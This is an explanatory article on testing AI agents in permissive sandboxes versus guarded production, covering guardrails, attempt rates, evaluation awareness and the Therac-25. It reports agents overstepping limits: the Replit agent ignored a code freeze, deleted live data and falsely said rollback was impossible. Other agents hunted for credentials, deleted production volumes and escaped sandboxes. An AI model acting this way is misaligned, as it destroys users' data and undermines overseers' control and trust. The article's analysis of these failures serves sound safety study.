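# Permissive development sandboxes versus locked-down production for testing AI agents

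## What differs between a development sandbox and production

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as a shell command or a database query, and the software around it runs the action and returns the result. The model then proposes the next action, and the loop continues until the model ends the task or something stops it. Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Code as Agent Harness*, call this software a harness and count tools, memory, sandboxes and permission boundaries among its parts. The same model can therefore run in very different harnesses. Developers usually try an agent first in a development sandbox, a test environment built so that mistakes do little harm, and then release it into production, the live setting with real users and real data. It matters whether an agent's behavior in the sandbox predicts its behavior in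 production, because much of the evidence about the agent comes from the sandbox, while most of what it could damage is in production.

### One repair job in two settings

Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to repair an online shop's database. A migration (a change to the database's structure) failed halfway through the orders table, and half the rows now have an empty column. In the sandbox, the agent works on a copy filled with invented orders. It inspects the table, tries a fix, gets an error, deletes the whole table, rebuilds it from a script and refills it. The tests pass. The agent did all this without anyone's approval, which the sandbox doesn't require.

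In production the agent makes the same diagnosis and proposes the same deletion. This time a classifier, a second model that checks each command, refuses it. The agent then writes a slower fix that fills the column row by row, and an engineer approves it. A good deal has changed between the two runs:

| | Development sandbox | Production |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Any command, deletions included | Reading is free; changes need clearance |
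| Credentials | An administrator password that opens only the copy | A read-only account, plus a second one for approved changes |
| Network reach | None, or a few servers for software packages | Internal services and an approved list of outside addresses |
| Data | A few hundred invented orders | Years of customers' orders |
| Classifiers | Off | On, for every command |
| Approval steps | None | An engineer confirms anything irreversible |
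| Monitoring | A log that someone reads if the test fails | Live alerts and an audit trail |
| What the prompt allows | Resetting the database at will | Repairs that keep every record |

The right-hand column is close to how companies run such agents. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the controls on the company's internal use of its coding agent, Codex. Codex can write only in certain places. A network policy allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Credentials are kept in the operating system's secure store. Rules allow harmless commands and hold back dangerous ones, and the logs record prompts, approval decisions, tool results and each network request the policy allowed or denied.

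The proposed deletion is plausible. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, keeps an internal log of agents overstepping, and *How we built Claude Code auto mode* mentions one entry in which an agent attempted to run migrations against a production database.

The difference in the last row of the table determines what counts as misbehavior. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent issuing a refund, which is allowed while the agent holds a valid delegation but forbidden once someone has revoked it. Likewise, deleting the orders table in the sandbox above was a sensible shortcut that the prompt had invited, so counting sandbox deletions doesn't estimate how often the agent would destroy records against instructions. To estimate that, an evaluator has to give the agent production's instructions in the sandbox and leave the forbidden action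 possible.

### Guardrails and containment

A setting can be "permissive" because nothing refuses the actions an agent proposes, or because the agent can reach a lot. A guardrail is any mechanism outside the model that blocks, stops or redirects a proposed action. Containment is the set of limits on what the agent can reach (network, files, credentials), regardless of what it is allowed to attempt. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* makes much the same distinction between supervising what an agent does and limiting what it is able to do.

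Products already treat the two as separate settings. In Codex, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox* documentation, one setting fixes which files the agent can change and whether its commands can use the network, and another fixes when it must stop and ask. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, offers an even cleaner separation. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes two modes with identical file and network limits; in one, commands inside those limits run automatically, and in the other each command goes through the permission process. (Both companies use "sandbox" for containment that ships with the live product, so the word alone does not tell a reader whether something is a test.)

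With two axes there are four combinations, and all of them exist.

A proper permissive sandbox combines few guardrails with tight containment. The agent can take most actions without being refused because the sandbox's builders intend to leave nothing of value within its reach. Anthropic's reference development container for Claude Code is built this way so that the agent can run unattended, without approval for each action.

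Many guardrails and tight containment together give locked-down production, of which OpenAI's internal use of Codex is a fair example.

An agent can also have many guardrails but loose containment. For example, the database agent could have a password with full write access while a classifier checks its every command. Anthropic built Claude Code's "auto mode", in which a classifier replaces the human approver, partly for places where limits on the environment are unavailable.

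That leaves few guardrails and loose containment. Codex has a full-access configuration with no file or network boundary and no approval prompts. On the guardrail side, Claude Code's equivalent is a mode that bypasses permission checks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in this bypass mode. *Same Operation, Different Permission* suggests that users tired of false refusals may switch the guardrail off.

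A test can end up in this last combination by accident. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), internal OpenAI models escaped their evaluation sandbox in 2026 through a vulnerable package proxy, a server that fetches software for machines otherwise cut off from the internet. In Anthropic's cybersecurity testing, a misconfiguration gave evaluation machines live internet access, and models that the testers meant to isolate compromised the production systems of three organizations. The safety of a permissive sandbox depends on its containment, and testers can't infer from the absence of refusals that the containment holds.

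### Capability, propensity, attempts and harm

A model's capability is what it can do when it tries and nothing stops it, and its propensity is how often it chooses to do something in given conditions. Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) call these "can-do" and "would-do" in *PropensityBench*. To keep skill from affecting the measurement, they gave agents a harmful tool and a safe one, told them either would accomplish the task, and recorded which one the agents used.

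Regulation also reflects this distinction. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the EU's code of practice for AI models requires providers to consider a model's propensities and "affordances" (roughly, what it has access to) as well as its capabilities.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) warn in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* that common measures of propensity get mixed up with capability, or with refusal and policy mechanisms. If an agent has never deleted a production table, the record alone doesn't show whether it had no inclination to, lacked the password, failed to work out the right command, or was blocked by a classifier every time it tried.

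Two rates make the problem more exact. The attempt rate is the share of runs in which the agent tries a harmful or forbidden action, whether or not anything blocks it. The harm rate is the share of runs in which such an action takes effect. (In a contained test, the effect falls on the copy.)

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, built a test that comes close to measuring the attempt rate alone. Each of its 286 tasks has an instruction that authorizes some actions but not others, and the sandbox deliberately leaves the unauthorized ones unblocked. They note that an agent able to delete files does not necessarily have permission to do so. Across four models and 6,864 runs, agents exceeded their authorization in 19.2% of runs, ranging from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the model, its reasoning setting and the harness. Many of these unauthorized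 actions did no conventional damage, so the rate of damaging runs was lower than 19.2%.

In the simplest case a guardrail ends the run when it blocks something, each offending run contains one attempt, and anything that gets past the guardrail takes effect. Then

$$\text{harm rate} = \text{attempt rate} \times (1 - \text{share blocked}).$$

Two agents could each cause harm in 100 of 100,000 production runs, a rate of 0.1%, yet differ greatly in how often they attempt something forbidden. The first makes an attempt in only those 100 runs, and nothing blocks it. The second makes an attempt in 10,000 runs, and the guardrail blocks 99% of them. An operator who counts only incidents cannot tell these agents apart. Without the guardrail, the first agent would still cause harm in 100 runs, while the second would cause harm in 10,000. The second agent is also much more sensitive to small failures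 of the guardrail, since its harm rate would double if the share blocked fell from 99% to 98%.

Removing a guardrail multiplies the harm rate by 1 ÷ (1 − share blocked), as long as the agent's behavior stays the same. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. At those rates, removing the human reviewer would raise harm by about 16%, and removing the classifier would raise it about ninefold. On an earlier set of 52 real cases of overeager behavior, the classifier missed 17%, which gives a factor of about six. These factors hold for those particular commands. The human figure also comes from a test environment rather than the testers' own projects, so the refusal rate in daily work may differ.

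A record of the commands a guardrail blocked is more useful to an operator than a count of incidents, but it includes some harmless commands and misses some dangerous ones. In Anthropic's tests of the earlier version, the classifier also blocked 0.4% of harmless commands. If ten out of 10,000 commands were dangerous, a classifier with those error rates would block about eight of the ten and about 40 of the rest. Counting every blocked command as a forbidden attempt would overstate the number of attempts nearly fivefold.

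### Two inferences, and how they fail

An evaluator can use sandbox results to forecast harm in production. The evaluator measures how often the agent attempts harmful actions in the sandbox, separately measures what share of attempts the guardrail blocks, and multiplies the attempt rate by the share that gets through. An operator can also use production results to predict behavior under fewer restrictions. An operator who sees few incidents in production might conclude that the agent would behave well with fewer guardrails, or that the model is incapable of doing damage.

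The second inference is harder. The two agents above have identical incident records, and where a block ended the run, there is no record of what the agent would have done next. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore advises operators to log runs under the most permissive guardrail that is still safe and to use that log to estimate what would happen under stricter ones. Estimating what would happen under a looser guardrail takes additional evidence. Even estimates for a stricter guardrail depend on the agent behaving the same in both settings up to the moment of the block, and on nothing else having changed. Those conditions can fail if the agent adapts to a refusal or recognizes which setting it is in, or if the settings differ in something other than permissions.

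**Adapting to a refusal.** Many products use a retry gate, which blocks an action but lets the agent continue its run. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, when Codex's automatic reviewer denies a request, the agent is told to find a materially safer path or to stop and ask the user. Claude Code does something similar, and falls back to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

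Restrictions can provoke behavior that an unrestricted test would not reveal. In one case from Anthropic's log, an agent hit an authorization error partway through a task and, without asking, began searching settings and configuration files for other credentials. It would never have started that search in a permissive sandbox where the first password worked. Multiplying the sandbox's attempt rate by the share of attempts that production blocks therefore does not account for this kind of behavior.

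**Recognizing the setting.** Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, in a test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures it in two ways in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026). "Unprompted" awareness means the model brings up the possibility of a test on its own, and "prompted" awareness is its ability to tell test transcripts from real ones when asked. The institute had models act as research assistants in a simulated AI company, where they had a chance to sabotage safety work. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%.

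Souly and colleagues distinguish between cues in the environment that reveal a test, such as implausible replies from a tool, and cues in the task itself. For the database agent, three hundred orders all placed on the same afternoon would be an environmental cue. Better simulation can remove environmental cues. When the institute ran ordinary coding tasks through its improved test software, the best model picked out the test from a pair of transcripts only 62% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The sabotage scenarios remained easier to identify as tests. Souly and colleagues argue that when the task itself makes the model suspicious, its test behaviour is still a better guide to its behaviour in deployment if the same tasks also occur there, because the model would be suspicious there too. That seems right, but it helps little with rare, high-stakes tasks that the model has not yet been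 given in deployment.

A model that never mentions a test may still have noticed one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on six models. In every model, a probe could separate test prompts from deployment prompts better than chance. Identifying when a model has silently recognized a particular test is harder. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that no earlier method could label individual cases of recognition while also keeping the model from voicing it in most of them. A model might also recognize that a toy database is a test and still repair it exactly as it would a real one, and the transcript may not show whether recognition changed its behavior. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment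 of a frontier model because the model spoke of being tested so often that the evaluator considered its results unreliable.

Software engineers have long tried to keep test and production environments as alike as possible, a practice known as dev/prod parity. With agents, seemingly trivial differences can change behavior a great deal. In *PropensityBench*, OpenAI's o4-mini had a propensity score, which measures how often a model takes the harmful option, of 15.8% when the harmful tool had an alarming name. The score was 59.3% when the name sounded harmless, although the tool did the same thing and carried the same explicit warnings. Operational pressure, such as a deadline or a shortage of resources, also raised the scores of all the models that Sehwag and colleagues analyzed closely.

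A sandbox for the database agent could easily differ from production by having a tool called "wipe_test_table" and no customers waiting for the shop to reopen. If the agent deletes tables more often in one setting than in the other, these differences may be the cause, rather than the guardrails. *AI Sandboxes* (2026), a survey of test environments, lists exaggerated claims that simulation results carry over to reality as a recurring failure.

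## Software engineering: matching test and production environments

Most software passes through several environments before it reaches users. A developer writes code and tries it on a workstation. A server combines it with everyone else's changes and runs automated tests, often after every change, and testers may then check the result by hand in a separate test environment. The next environment is staging, which engineers make as similar to production as is practical. They use it to rehearse installation scripts and database migrations and to measure how the system performs under load. The last environment is production, where engineers usually respond to a faulty release by restoring the previous version. Small companies merge some of these stages, and large ones add more.

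The same code runs in each environment, but the environments differ. Passing tests in staging is therefore evidence that the code will work in production only to the extent that staging matches production in whatever the code depends on. Engineers have learned what code depends on mostly from failures.

### The parity rule

Developers at Heroku, a company that hosts web applications, drafted twelve rules for building them, which Adam Wiggins presented around 2011. The tenth rule is to keep development, staging and production as similar as possible. The Twelve-Factor App's *Dev/prod parity* names three gaps that make this harder. Code may wait weeks or months for release (the time gap), developers write the code but operations engineers deploy it (the personnel gap), and a developer's laptop may run a different operating system, web server and database from the live site (the tools gap). It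 recommends releasing code within hours or even minutes, having developers help deploy their code and watch it run, and using the same tools in every environment.

Much of the page concerns backing services, the databases, queues and caches that an application relies on. A developer may want to run SQLite, a small database that needs no server, on a laptop while the live site runs PostgreSQL. Adapter libraries let the same code work with either by translating commands, but the two databases still behave differently. By default, SQLite will store the word "unknown" in a column meant for whole numbers, whereas PostgreSQL rejects it. A migration that filled gaps in the shop's orders table with "unknown" could pass every test on the laptop and then fail on the live site. The Twelve-Factor App says that "tiny incompatibilities" of this sort cause code that passed its tests to fail in production,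 and that the friction discourages frequent releases. It recommends using the same type and version of each backing service in every environment.

That advice comes from experience, and the page gives no count of the failures that parity prevents. Practitioners also disagree about how closely the environments should match. O'Reilly's *Environment parity for rapidly deployed cloud-native apps* includes security rules and firewalls, which are similar to an agent's permissions. The podcast *Software Delivery in Small Batches* recommends parity for services a team controls, such as its own database, but would keep outside services out of development and test altogether. A team that follows this advice needs a stand-in for outside services such as a payment company. A crude stand-in may be enough for ordinary code, but it is riskier for an agent because implausible replies from a tool are among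 the cues by which a model can recognize a test.

### Failures that escape testing

Gazzola, Mariani, Pastore and Pezzè (2017) tried to determine from bug reports how many failures a better test environment could have caught. For *An Exploratory Study of Field Failures*, they read 567 reports: 412 for three plugins to the programming tool Eclipse, 99 for the office suite OpenOffice and 56 for Nuxeo, a web-based content manager. After dropping reports that held too little information, they studied 119 in detail and sorted the faults into five classes by the reason testing had missed them.

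| Class of fault | Why testing missed it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Irreproducible execution condition | Nobody could create the condition before release | A database plugin ignored classes that used a feature Java gained only later |
| Unknown application condition | Nothing in the specification hinted at the case | A plugin could not retrieve folders whose names ended in a blank |
| Unknown environment condition | The surroundings behaved in an undocumented way | A plugin crashed under heavy load because one version of the Java runtime reordered its operations |
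| Combinatorial explosion | There were too many combinations to try | A file comparison failed on a link to a file that had since moved |
| Bad testing | A basic test was missing | A plugin reported a conflict between two identical files |

The first four classes made up 70% of the sample, or 83 faults. Gazzola and colleagues call these "field-intrinsic", meaning they would escape any reasonable testing before release. Combinatorial explosion was the most common class. Of the 83 faults, 78% appeared only in combination with something in the user's environment, most often a file or other resource (49%) or the operating system (20%).

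It is easy to read too much into the 70% figure. Only two of the faults depended on conditions that nobody could have created in advance. Testers could have made a folder whose name ends in a space, for example, but had no reason to. Where Gazzola and colleagues could count the steps needed to trigger a failure, 77% of cases took three or fewer. They also classified the faults using their own judgment of what a reasonable tester would try, sometimes without access to the specification, and they studied only desktop and web applications.

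Results from larger systems are more encouraging. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) examined 198 serious user-reported failures in five distributed data systems, which spread storage or computation across many machines. Although these systems typically run on large clusters, three machines were enough to reproduce 98% of the failures. Unit tests, which exercise one small piece of code by itself, could reproduce 77%. Of the 48 failures that affected all or most users, 92% came from mishandling an error the software had already detected, and simple tests of the error-handling code would have exposed 58%.

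These results conflict less than they seem to. Yuan and colleagues started from known failures and worked out how small a setup could reproduce them, whereas Gazzola and colleagues considered whether testers could reasonably have found the failures beforehand. Yuan and colleagues also found that most failures needed more than one triggering event, and that the order of events mattered in 88% of those cases, so a tester has a vast number of sequences to try. A modest test environment can usually reproduce a failure once someone knows the trigger, but choosing the triggers in advance is much harder.

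The finding about error handling implies that permissive sandboxes miss part of an agent's behavior. Code for handling errors runs only when something goes wrong, so a test in which everything works never reaches it. Likewise, evaluators can't see how an agent responds to a denied request if the sandbox never denies one. To match production, the sandbox would also have to deny the requests that production denies and include expired passwords.

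New test suites can also miss the kinds of bugs that earlier ones missed. In *What Makes Software Bugs Escape Testing?*, Cotroneo, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) compared about 7,000 defects that developers of open-source projects had caught before release with as many that had escaped. The escaped defects clustered in older code that developers had changed often. (An automatic procedure sorted the defects using the text and labels of each bug report; in a hand check of 400 reports, 3% were in the wrong group.) Cotroneo and colleagues warn of survivorship bias, because tools designed around the bugs that testing already catches will be poor at finding the others. An evaluator who writes new sandbox scenarios by varying the ones in which agents have misbehaved before could likewise miss other kinds of misbehavior.

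Some causes of failure rarely occur outside production. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) found that configuration errors were the most common cause in failure reports from Microsoft's and Google's cloud services, followed by overloads and network problems. A staging environment needs some of its own configuration, such as addresses and passwords, and it rarely carries production's full load.

### Testing in production

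Engineers therefore also test in production, or with production traffic. In a canary release, a new version goes to a few machines or users first, and reaches the rest only if it works well there. With shadow traffic, the new version receives copies of real requests while the old version keeps serving users. Fault injection means breaking something on purpose to see whether the rest of the system keeps working. Gazzola and colleagues cite Netflix, which injects faults into its live systems to check scenarios it cannot test in-house.

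Meta combines shadow traffic with canary releases. Many changes first go to a pre-production tier that receives shadow traffic, according to *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026). KL and colleagues call this tier an easy place to find obvious defects, but say it cannot fully match production's scale, mix of hardware or load on other services. The changes then spread through production in phases. At each phase, automated health checks compare machines with and without the change on measures such as crashes and error rates, and a bad result pauses or reverses the release. KL and colleagues report that these checks prevent a significant number of serious incidents each year from changes that had passed every earlier test.

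A canary release limits the damage from a bad change by exposing few users to it, but for the same reason it is poor at detecting rare failures. Suppose an agent handles 100,000 tasks a day and does something harmful in one of every 10,000. A canary release that covers 1% of tasks for a day sees 1,000 of them, and the chance that all 1,000 are clean is

$$(1 - 0.0001)^{1000} \approx 0.90.$$

The new version would pass nine times out of ten, and then cause about ten harmful incidents a day after full release. KL and colleagues advise skipping some checks on the smallest groups because those checks lack statistical power. They also describe regressions that appear only after hours of traffic, and checks that raise so many false alarms that engineers stop investigating. A year of work on the checks cut the false positive rate from 12.1% to 2.7%.

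Health checks of this kind work best on failures that show up in a metric. In the 2017 study, 53% of the field-intrinsic failures were silent, meaning that the program carried on and a user without prior knowledge of it would not have noticed anything wrong. An agent that fills a column with plausible but wrong values also fails silently, without raising any error rate.

Testing against production can also damage production. *FIRE* (Nadgowda, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes how a second team at Meta replays recorded requests through new versions of its recommendation software before release. The version under test serves no users, but some of its calls still go to live services. The team accepts this because full isolation weakens the test. Simulated services may omit important interactions, and complete copies need current data and scarce hardware. In one incident, replayed requests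 triggered a dormant timing fault in a shared ranking service, and its workers (the individual running copies of the service) began to crash and restart. Ordinary traffic had rarely triggered the fault, but replaying requests from that traffic at a controlled rate changed their timing. In another incident, a faulty new version sent malformed data to a shared prediction service and left some of that service's workers unable to serve anyone until engineers restarted them.

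The team combines containment with guardrails. Where copying a service is practical, the team replays traffic to an isolated copy. Where it isn't, monitors watch the shared service and cancel the experiment after repeated signs of trouble, and the platform can confine experimental calls to a small set of workers. Over 90 days, the isolated ranking copies had more than 200,000 abnormal worker exits, none of which directly affected workers serving users. In a separate three-month period, the monitors cancelled about 5% of experiments on one ranking service. A monitor that checks at intervals can cut short a lasting problem, but it cannot prevent damage that a single request does at once, a limit that also matters for agents. Nadgowda and colleagues conclude that preventing such damage requires a check before the service accepts the request.

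It takes fewer resources to bring data from the field back to the test suite. Gazzola, Mariani and Orru (2022), in *Testing Software in Production Environments with Data from the Field*, adapted the existing tests of two Java libraries to run on field data. The adapted tests reached 64% of the faults that the original suites had missed, but exposed only 33% of the failures.

Canary releases are easier to adapt to agents than shadow traffic. A canary release of an agent normally runs with every guardrail in place, so it measures the harm rate of the whole system. It gives the attempt rate only if someone also records and reviews what the guardrails blocked. With shadow traffic, engineers can compare two versions of a recommendation system on the same request because the request ends with an answer, but each action an agent takes can depend on the results of earlier ones. If a shadow copy of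 the database agent proposes to delete the orders table and its harness discards the command, the table is still there at the next step, and from then on the run differs from what would have happened if the command had been carried out.

### The Therac-20 and the Therac-25

The best-known case of software losing its safeguards comes from radiation therapy. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs it from lawsuits, government files and correspondence. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) and the French company CGR had built the Therac-20, which treated patients with either electrons or X-rays. They based it on an older machine that worked without a computer, and added a computer only for convenience. They kept the older machine's interlocks, which physically stop the beam when something is out of place.

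AECL then built the Therac-25 around computer control from the start. It reused software routines from earlier machines, including the Therac-20, but chose not to duplicate all their hardware protections, so much of the machine's safety now depended on software. A 1983 safety analysis assumed that testing on a simulator and in the field had reduced programming errors, and excluded any that remained. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, without justification. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses.

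In March 1986, at a cancer center in Tyler, Texas, an operator typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She corrected the entry, quickly confirmed the other values and turned on the beam. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and displayed a dose far below the prescription. It often paused for trivial reasons, so she pressed the key to proceed. Leveson and Turner report that later simulations put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, roughly 90 to 140 times the 180 rads intended. The patient died five months later. In April the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died within three weeks.

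The fault was in how the program's tasks shared information. When the operator finished filling in the screen, one task read the type of beam and set the machine's operating values. If she then changed the type of beam, that task could miss the change while a second task detected it and moved the machine's turntable to match the new entry. The program did not check that the operating values matched the turntable's position. A high-current beam could then reach the patient without the scanning that normally spreads it out. The radiation exceeded what the dose sensors could measure, so they gave a low reading.

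Tests had not found the fault, even after the first accident at Tyler. AECL engineers spent a day on the machine without reproducing the malfunction, and the center put it back into service. After the second accident, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could produce the message themselves. It appeared only when the prescription was edited quickly, as someone does after entering hundreds of them, and Hager needed practice to do it at will. An AECL engineer who tried the next day failed until Hager explained how fast he had to type. The company had tested the right machine with the right software, but without an experienced operator's typing speed.

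Frank Borger, a physicist at a University of Chicago center that used a Therac-20 for teaching, heard about the Tyler accidents and tried to reproduce the fault on his machine. At first he could not. Then he noticed that whenever a new class of students began using the machine, fuses blew and breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week, and then the problem stopped for months. New students make many mistakes and correct them in odd ways. Borger experimented and found that certain editing sequences coincided with the blown fuses, and that the same bug was the cause. No patient was at risk, because independent circuits on the Therac-20 monitored the scanning of the electron beam and kept the beam from turning on.

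Before the Tyler accidents, an engineer who judged the shared software by its record on the Therac-20 would have found no injuries. But the interlocks stopped the beam whenever the software made the error, so the record would have looked the same whether the error never happened or happened every week. The record was good evidence about the software and interlocks together, but nearly worthless as evidence about the software alone, which is what anyone removing the interlocks needed. Leveson and Turner make the general point that safety is a property of the system in which software runs, so software that is safe in one system may not be safe when reused in another. Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, a retrospective on the case, says that confidence in reuse is still rampant.

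The blown fuses were better evidence, and they had been accumulating since the Chicago center acquired its machine. Each one that Borger traced to the bug was a sign of an error that the hardware had stopped. Nobody had recognized this, because a blown fuse looked like an electrical problem and caused only a delay. Borger had no reason to connect the fuses with the software until two accidents happened on another machine.

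The Therac-25 lacked those interlocks, but its early record was not much more informative. The Tyler center had treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first serious accident. If each patient counts as an independent trial, 500 patients without an accident rule out only accident rates above about 0.6% per patient, at 95% confidence. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) eventually decided that software alone could not assure safety, and AECL added hardware protections, including a circuit that shuts off the beam after one pulse of unsafe radiation. An FDA official quoted by Leveson and Turner could not say with certainty that all the software problems were gone, but was confident that the new safety features would prevent another catastrophe.

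### From machines to agents

An operator who drops the approval step because a coding agent has never damaged the live database is relying on the same kind of record. To correct this, the operator can count what the guardrail blocked and examine why, as Borger did with his fuses. A log of refused commands is far easier to interpret than a box of blown fuses.

It is worth testing an agent both with production's guardrails and without them, because the two tests measure different things. The parity rule supports the first test, and the Therac case supports the second, run somewhere that nobody can get hurt. With the guardrails on, evaluators can estimate how much harm the whole system will do in production. Turning the guardrails off and changing nothing else helps show how much harm they prevent. A typical permissive sandbox is poorly suited to either test, because its builders have usually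 changed the data, the instructions and the tools along with the guardrails.

Agents differ from the engineering cases in three ways, the mildest of which is randomness. Yuan and colleagues found that 74% of the failures they studied would always recur given the right sequence of inputs, so an engineer could often confirm a fix by running the sequence again. An agent may choose differently each time it gets the same task, so an evaluator has to estimate a failure rate from many runs.

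A more serious problem is that the agent may recognize the test. An ordinary program runs the same instructions in staging as in production unless someone has written it to do otherwise, and differences between the environments matter only if the code depends on them. Engineers can often list those dependencies, which is why "same type and version of each service" is a usable rule. A model may respond to anything in its input, including the date on an order or the name of a tool, so nobody can write a complete list of what has to match. It may also behave better because it suspects a test, which would make the agent look better than it is in the very situations meant to reveal its faults.

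AI agents differ most from the Therac-20 in what happens after a block. When the Therac-20's breakers tripped, the machine shut down. Its software did not try another way to turn on the beam, so the number of trips was a fair guide to how often the same operators would have triggered the fault on a machine without interlocks. An agent behind a retry gate continues running and may try again. Five refusals in the log could be five attempts at one deletion in a single run, which would have contained only one attempt without the guardrail.

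## Coding agents with access to production: the Replit deletion and permission modes

In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live data. A retry gate records the actions it refuses, but there was no gate between this agent and the database. Replit's users describe an app in ordinary language, and an agent writes the code and sets up the database. The customer was Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. According to SaaStr, he had spent nine days and more than 100 hours on an app whose database held records of 1,206 executives and nearly as many companies.

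### The July 2025 deletion

Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze". Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes his directive as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", and SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent kept changing code anyway, then ran commands that wiped the database.

The freeze did not change the agent's permissions. According to SaaStr, the agent had direct access to production data during development because the development and live versions of the app shared a single database. Lemkin had assumed that each version had its own. SaaStr adds that Replit's architecture had no way to enforce a freeze, so the freeze existed only as text in the model's input. That text made the deletion unauthorized and may have made a deletion less likely, but it could not block one.

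Afterwards the agent wrote that it had run commands without permission and had "panicked" when its queries came back empty. It also told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. That was false: in a post that LatestLY reprinted, Lemkin reported that the rollback had worked. SaaStr describes the agent's behavior as an attempt at concealment, but ignorance would explain the false claim equally well. SaaStr itself notes that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. (Lemkin could have checked, since The Stack found that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that included database changes.)

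The agent's confession is weak evidence too. Lemkin's question, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, included his claim that the agent had deleted the database without permission during a freeze, and a model can produce a plausible motive on request. A log of the commands would be much better evidence. In a post that NDTV reproduced, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised a postmortem and a refund.

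Masad wrote that an agent "in development" had deleted production data, which he called "unacceptable". Fortune (2025) reported that he announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a planning-only mode in which the agent can discuss the app without altering it. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reported that the separation began as a beta feature. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database and reads it through a read-only copy. Changes to the database's structure reach production only when the user publishes the app. Replit then flags anything that could remove data, offers a trial on a copy of production, and waits for approval.

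Separating the development and production databases limits the damage whether or not the model obeys. If the agent ignored eleven warnings today and ran the same commands, it would empty only the development database. Some risk remains when the user approves changes, because a column that the agent dropped in development then disappears from production too. Replit's documentation also warns that a renamed column loses its data unless the user confirms the rename. SaaStr welcomed Replit's changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

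### Later cases and Amazon's reply

PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms, lost its production database on April 24, 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it ran into a credential mismatch. The agent decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and sent a single request to Railway, the company that hosted the data. The request deleted the production volume and the backups stored with it.

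Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could delete volumes. He writes that Railway's tokens could not be restricted at all. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower tokens existed but that the setup process did not make the right choice obvious. Both agree that Crane's token had far more access than its job required. Abdelwahab adds that Railway's web dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that a person could undo them, but deletions through the API, which the agent used, took effect immediately. Railway later recovered the data and extended the delay to the API.

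The agent had also been given written rules. When Crane asked for an explanation, it quoted one against guessing and another against destructive git commands that the user had not requested. Git manages versions of code, so the second rule, read literally, did not cover deleting a storage volume. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. In a properly contained staging environment, the same act would have been a harmless shortcut. Crane concludes that "system prompts are advisory, not enforcing".

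A smaller case involved no prohibition. The evidence for it is thinner, because *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* (Antipov, 2026), a report for the Russian site SecurityLab, retells a developer's Reddit post. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to a personal project's live database. The agent ran a command that compares database structures and specified the live database as the scratch database, which the tool empties before it starts. This affected all 22 tables, and backups restored only part of the data.

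Amazon disputes the cause of a similar event. According to the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) let the company's Kiro coding agent make changes in December 2025, and the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". This caused a 13-hour interruption to a system customers use to track their cloud spending. The newspaper cites four people familiar with the matter. Employees told it that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that nobody had required the usual second approval.

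Amazon replied publicly that the cause was user error in the form of a misconfigured role, and that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. It said the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. It has since made peer review mandatory for production access. Amazon had also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorization by default and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". The newspaper reported that an AI tool was involved in a second outage at AWS. Amazon called that claim entirely false, and a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

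The two sides largely agree about the permissions. Amazon is right that anyone with that role could have done the damage, which is a good reason to fix the role. But its reply does not establish how often Kiro would propose deleting a live environment. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, and gave no rates that outsiders could compare.

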